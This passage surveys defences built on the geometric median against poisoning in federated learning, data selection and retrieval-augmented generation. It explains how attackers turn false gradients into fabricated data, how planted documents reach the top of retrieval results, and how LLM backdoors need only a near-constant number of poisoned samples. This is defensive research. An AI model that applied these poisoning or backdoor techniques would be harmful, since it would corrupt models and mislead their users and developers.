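The minimum-diameter method did better than its theory suggested. Hostile clients can in principle keep two groups of honest participants apart forever, but this did not seem to happen under the sign-flip attack, and the models still learned. An attacker who deliberately created such a split might get a different result.

### An early baseline

In 2019, Pillutla and colleagues ran experiments with far more devices. They compared RFA, their approximate geometric median, with plain averaging on two tasks. The first was recognising handwritten characters, with 1,000 devices that each held one person's handwriting. The second was predicting the next letter in Shakespeare's plays, with 628 devices that each held the lines of one role. The corrupted devices carried up to a quarter of the total weight.

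In the strongest attack, the corrupted devices sent parameters that reversed the average. Plain averaging then diverged in every case but one, while RFA still converged. In the exception, the corrupted devices carried 1 per cent of the weight, and a given round had only about a 5 per cent chance of including a corrupted device.

The median helped much less against poisoned data than against poisoned updates. Pillutla and colleagues inverted the colours of the images or reversed the text on corrupted devices, which then trained as usual. RFA was more robust than averaging for a linear model, but the two performed similarly for the neural networks.

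### Turning a false gradient into false data

Poisoned data can do as much harm as a false gradient under some conditions. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove this in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* for personalised federated learning, in which each user has a personal model and all users share a global one. Training minimises each user's loss plus a penalty for the distance between that user's model and the global one.

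Suppose ten users each fit a straight line through the origin, so every model is a single number, the slope. Nine of the users are honest and have so much data that their slopes stay at 0. If the penalty is the squared distance, the global model is the average of the ten slopes, so if the tenth user is an attacker who wants a global slope of 1, the attacker needs a personal slope of 10.

In a gradient attack, the attacker sends the gradients that a personal slope of 10 would produce. To get the same result with data, it reports many examples whose output is ten times their input. Training then gives the attacker a personal slope of about 10, and the global slope ends near 1. In the data attack, the attacker follows the protocol and can show its data if asked.

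The general proof works the same way. A gradient attack that converges corresponds to a fixed personal model, and the attacker generates data from that model. The reverse direction is simpler, because a user who trains honestly on poisoned data already sends harmful gradients.

The theorem assumes that losses are convex, the learning rate is constant and the gradient attack converges. It also assumes that any user with enough data can recover their preferred model, whatever the other users send. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that standard forms of linear regression and classification meet this condition. Neural networks generally do not have convex losses, so the theorem does not usually cover them. It also does not limit how many false examples the attacker may need.

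The penalty determines how much either attack can achieve. If the penalty is the plain distance, the global model is the geometric median of the personal models, which stays at 0 in the example. Farhadkhani and colleagues recommend the smooth penalty √(1 + x²), where x is the distance between a personal model and the global model. The global slope then stays within 0.112, as in the earlier comparison. In their experiments, switching from squared distances to this penalty stopped attackers from manipulating the model arbitrarily.

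### When plain averaging does better

An attacker who can change only labels is much weaker. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of hackers who mark spam as legitimate while an organisation trains its spam filter. The affected workers otherwise compute and send their gradients correctly.

In a standard linear classifier, the gradient for each class on one example is the input multiplied by the difference between the predicted probability and the label. The probability and the label both lie between 0 and 1, so a wrong label can change the gradient only by a limited amount. If a share α of the workers have poisoned labels, and each poisoned gradient is within a distance A of the average honest gradient, then the average of all the gradients differs from the average honest gradient by at most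 αA.

Robust rules, by contrast, discount unusual gradients even when they are honest. Their error depends on heterogeneity, which is large when workers hold different classes of data. A poisoned gradient may then be no further from the honest average than many honest ones, so removing unusual gradients does more harm than the poison.

For example, suppose all gradients must lie between −1 and 1. Four honest workers send −1, four other honest workers send 1, and two poisoned workers also send 1. The average of the honest gradients is 0.

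| Rule | Output with poisoned labels | Output if the two workers could send 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.2 | 200 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Geometric median | 1 | 1 |

Averaging is the most accurate rule in the middle column but useless in the last one. Peng and colleagues prove that, when heterogeneity is large enough, no method can improve on averaging under label poisoning by more than a constant factor, whatever share of the workers is poisoned. Averaging also did better in their experiments, which poisoned up to about a tenth of the workers. The robust rules they analyse include the trimmed mean and centred clipping, which limits how far each vector can lie from a reference point.

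This result is consistent with the equivalence between false data and false gradients. In the straight-line example, the attacker could report any output, including one ten times the input, but a worker who flips labels can only swap one class for another. The comparison by Tripathi and colleagues has no label-flip result for averaging, so it does not show how the median and the average compare in practice under that attack.

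A server operator therefore has to decide which attack is more likely. Averaging may be the better choice on very uneven data if users supply labels but cannot alter the training software. It offers no protection if a participant can send any vector.

### Selecting training examples

The geometric median can also help before training starts. In *Geometric Median Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data*, Acharya, Sanghavi and colleagues (2025) use it to choose a small part of a large data set to train on. Many existing selection methods compare examples with the average of the data, and a few corrupted examples can shift that average.

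Their method turns every example into a vector with an existing encoder, such as the image model CLIP, and approximates the geometric median of these vectors. It then selects examples one at a time. After each choice, it adds the median minus the chosen vector to a running total. It next chooses the example whose vector lies furthest in the direction of this total, which pulls the average of the selection back towards the median.

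After k choices, the average of the selected examples differs from the median by the change in the running total divided by k. As long as the total stays bounded, this difference shrinks in proportion to 1/k, faster than the 1/√k rate for the error of a random sample. Acharya and colleagues prove the 1/k rate when fewer than half of the examples are corrupted. Some error remains however many examples the method selects, because the median itself can differ from the average of the clean data.

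The running total stays small only if the vectors have limited length. Suppose the median is 0, most examples lie at −1 or 1, and one outlier lies at 100. If the running total is positive, the method chooses the outlier first and then needs about 100 examples at −1 to compensate. An encoder that scales every vector to the same length avoids this problem.

The experiments cover image classification and image generation, with corrupted images, wrong labels and adversarial attacks. Acharya and colleagues report that their method consistently beats earlier ones, often by more than 10 per cent when corruption is high and the selected subset is small.

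### Poisoned documents in retrieval

RAGSentinel, the retrieval defence by Quan and colleagues, works as follows for each question:

1. Compute a separate encoder model's internal state for the question alone and for the question with each retrieved document. The difference is the document's shift.
2. Keep only the coordinates that respond strongly to at least one document, and shorten unusually long shifts.
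3. Subtract the average shift, which mainly reflects the topic that all the documents share.
4. Take the geometric median of the results. Score each document by the angle between its vector and the median, combined with the angles to its nearest neighbours.
5. Discard documents with high scores and give the language model at most half of the original set, which is five documents out of ten.

Quan and colleagues prove that the selected half contains no poisoned documents, provided that the poisoned documents are a minority of those retrieved, the honest ones resemble one another, and the poisoned ones differ clearly from them. This guarantee does not cover the language model's answer, which can be wrong even when every document is honest.

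These conditions are hard to meet. If one document in ten is poisoned, the distance from the origin to the average of the honest vectors must be more than 1.25 times the largest distance between any two honest vectors. Step 3 makes all ten vectors add up to zero, so the poisoned vector is nine times as far from the origin as the honest average, on the opposite side. The distance between the poisoned vector and the honest average must therefore be more than 12.5 times the largest distance between any two honest vectors. If no document is poisoned, the honest average is exactly zero and the certificate does not apply.

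Quan and colleagues tested the RAGSentinel filter on three language models against three attacks, using 100 questions from each of three data sets, with one poisoned document among ten. The models gave the attacker's answer to between 24 and 65 per cent of the questions without a defence, and to between 3 and 11 per cent with RAGSentinel.

The table shows one of the attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. The first number in each cell is the share of correct answers, and the second is the share of answers the attacker wanted.

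| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% / 38% | 43% / 51% | 60% / 32% |
| RobustRAG | 68% / 6% | 64% / 23% | 80% / 6% |
| TrustRAG | 80% / 9% | 67% / 19% | 89% / 8% |
| RAGSentinel | 68% / 3% | 60% / 6% | 71% / 5% |

RAGSentinel blocks the attack most often, but TrustRAG, which also draws on the language model's own knowledge, gives more correct answers on all three data sets. When there is no attack, RAGSentinel reduces this model's accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points, perhaps because it discards at least half of the documents, but it does not reduce Mistral-7B's accuracy on MS-MARCO. RAGSentinel also roughly doubles the time per question, from about half a second to one second.

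The protection weakens as the number of poisoned documents rises. When two of the ten retrieved documents were poisoned, the attack succeeded on less than 14 per cent of questions, but with four or more, the attacker's answer became more common than the correct one. The limit of one half applies to the retrieved documents, so an attacker needs to get only five planted documents into the top ten, even if the collection holds millions.

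Quan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the filter works and chose their documents to evade one part of it. The attack success rate rose only slightly, for example from 8 to 11 per cent on HotpotQA. These attackers could not query the encoder, and Quan and colleagues leave that stronger attack as an open problem.

### Small changes with large effects

A distance guarantee limits how far an attack can move the aggregated vector, but shifts of the same size can have different effects depending on their direction. Consider a classifier that multiplies 10,000 inputs by 10,000 weights and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every weight by 0.01, the weight vector moves a Euclidean distance of 1. For an input whose entries are randomly 1 or −1, this typically changes the score by about 1. If the signs of those entries all match the signs of the changes, the score changes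 by 100.

An attacker can exploit this difference with a backdoor, training the model to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger appears, such as a small sticker in a photograph, and to behave normally otherwise. If the honest sources' data never contains the trigger, their updates do little to counteract the change. The geometric median can move away from zero in a coordinate where every honest update is zero, as the earlier example of convex validity showed.

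Accuracy on ordinary images does not reveal a backdoor attack. In the experiments by Tripathi and colleagues, the model aggregated with the median reached 57.5 per cent accuracy under a backdoor attack and 57.8 per cent without one, but these figures do not measure whether the trigger worked. They conclude that aggregation alone cannot fully stop a well-made backdoor, and suggest also inspecting the model's internal activity.

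Overall scores can also hide poor performance on rare cases. Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, trained a detector of network attacks with ten clients, up to four of them hostile. The server used the coordinate-wise median, and the clients added noise to protect privacy. Under the strongest privacy setting, the detector had an overall F1 score, which counts both missed attacks and false alarms, of 0.74 out of 1, but it found only about half of the 80 shellcode attacks and one of the five worms.

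These rates were similar with and without hostile clients, so poisoning was probably not the cause. Tory and colleagues suspect that privacy noise and robust aggregation together suppress rare signals. Their experiments cannot separate the two effects, because all the runs with privacy noise used the median.

Backdoors pose a further problem for guarantees stated as fractions. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant. The largest data set was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share of poisoned text needed fell by roughly the same factor. They found the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the further training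 of an existing model.

The poisoned share was well below a limit of one half in all of Souly and colleagues' experiments, yet the backdoors worked, so a small poisoned share is not evidence that ordinary training is safe. They did not test the geometric median or other robust aggregation rules, so their result does not show that these rules would fail. An experiment to test whether a robust rule prevents the backdoors would have to measure how often the trigger works as the data set grows and the number of poisoned documents stays the same.
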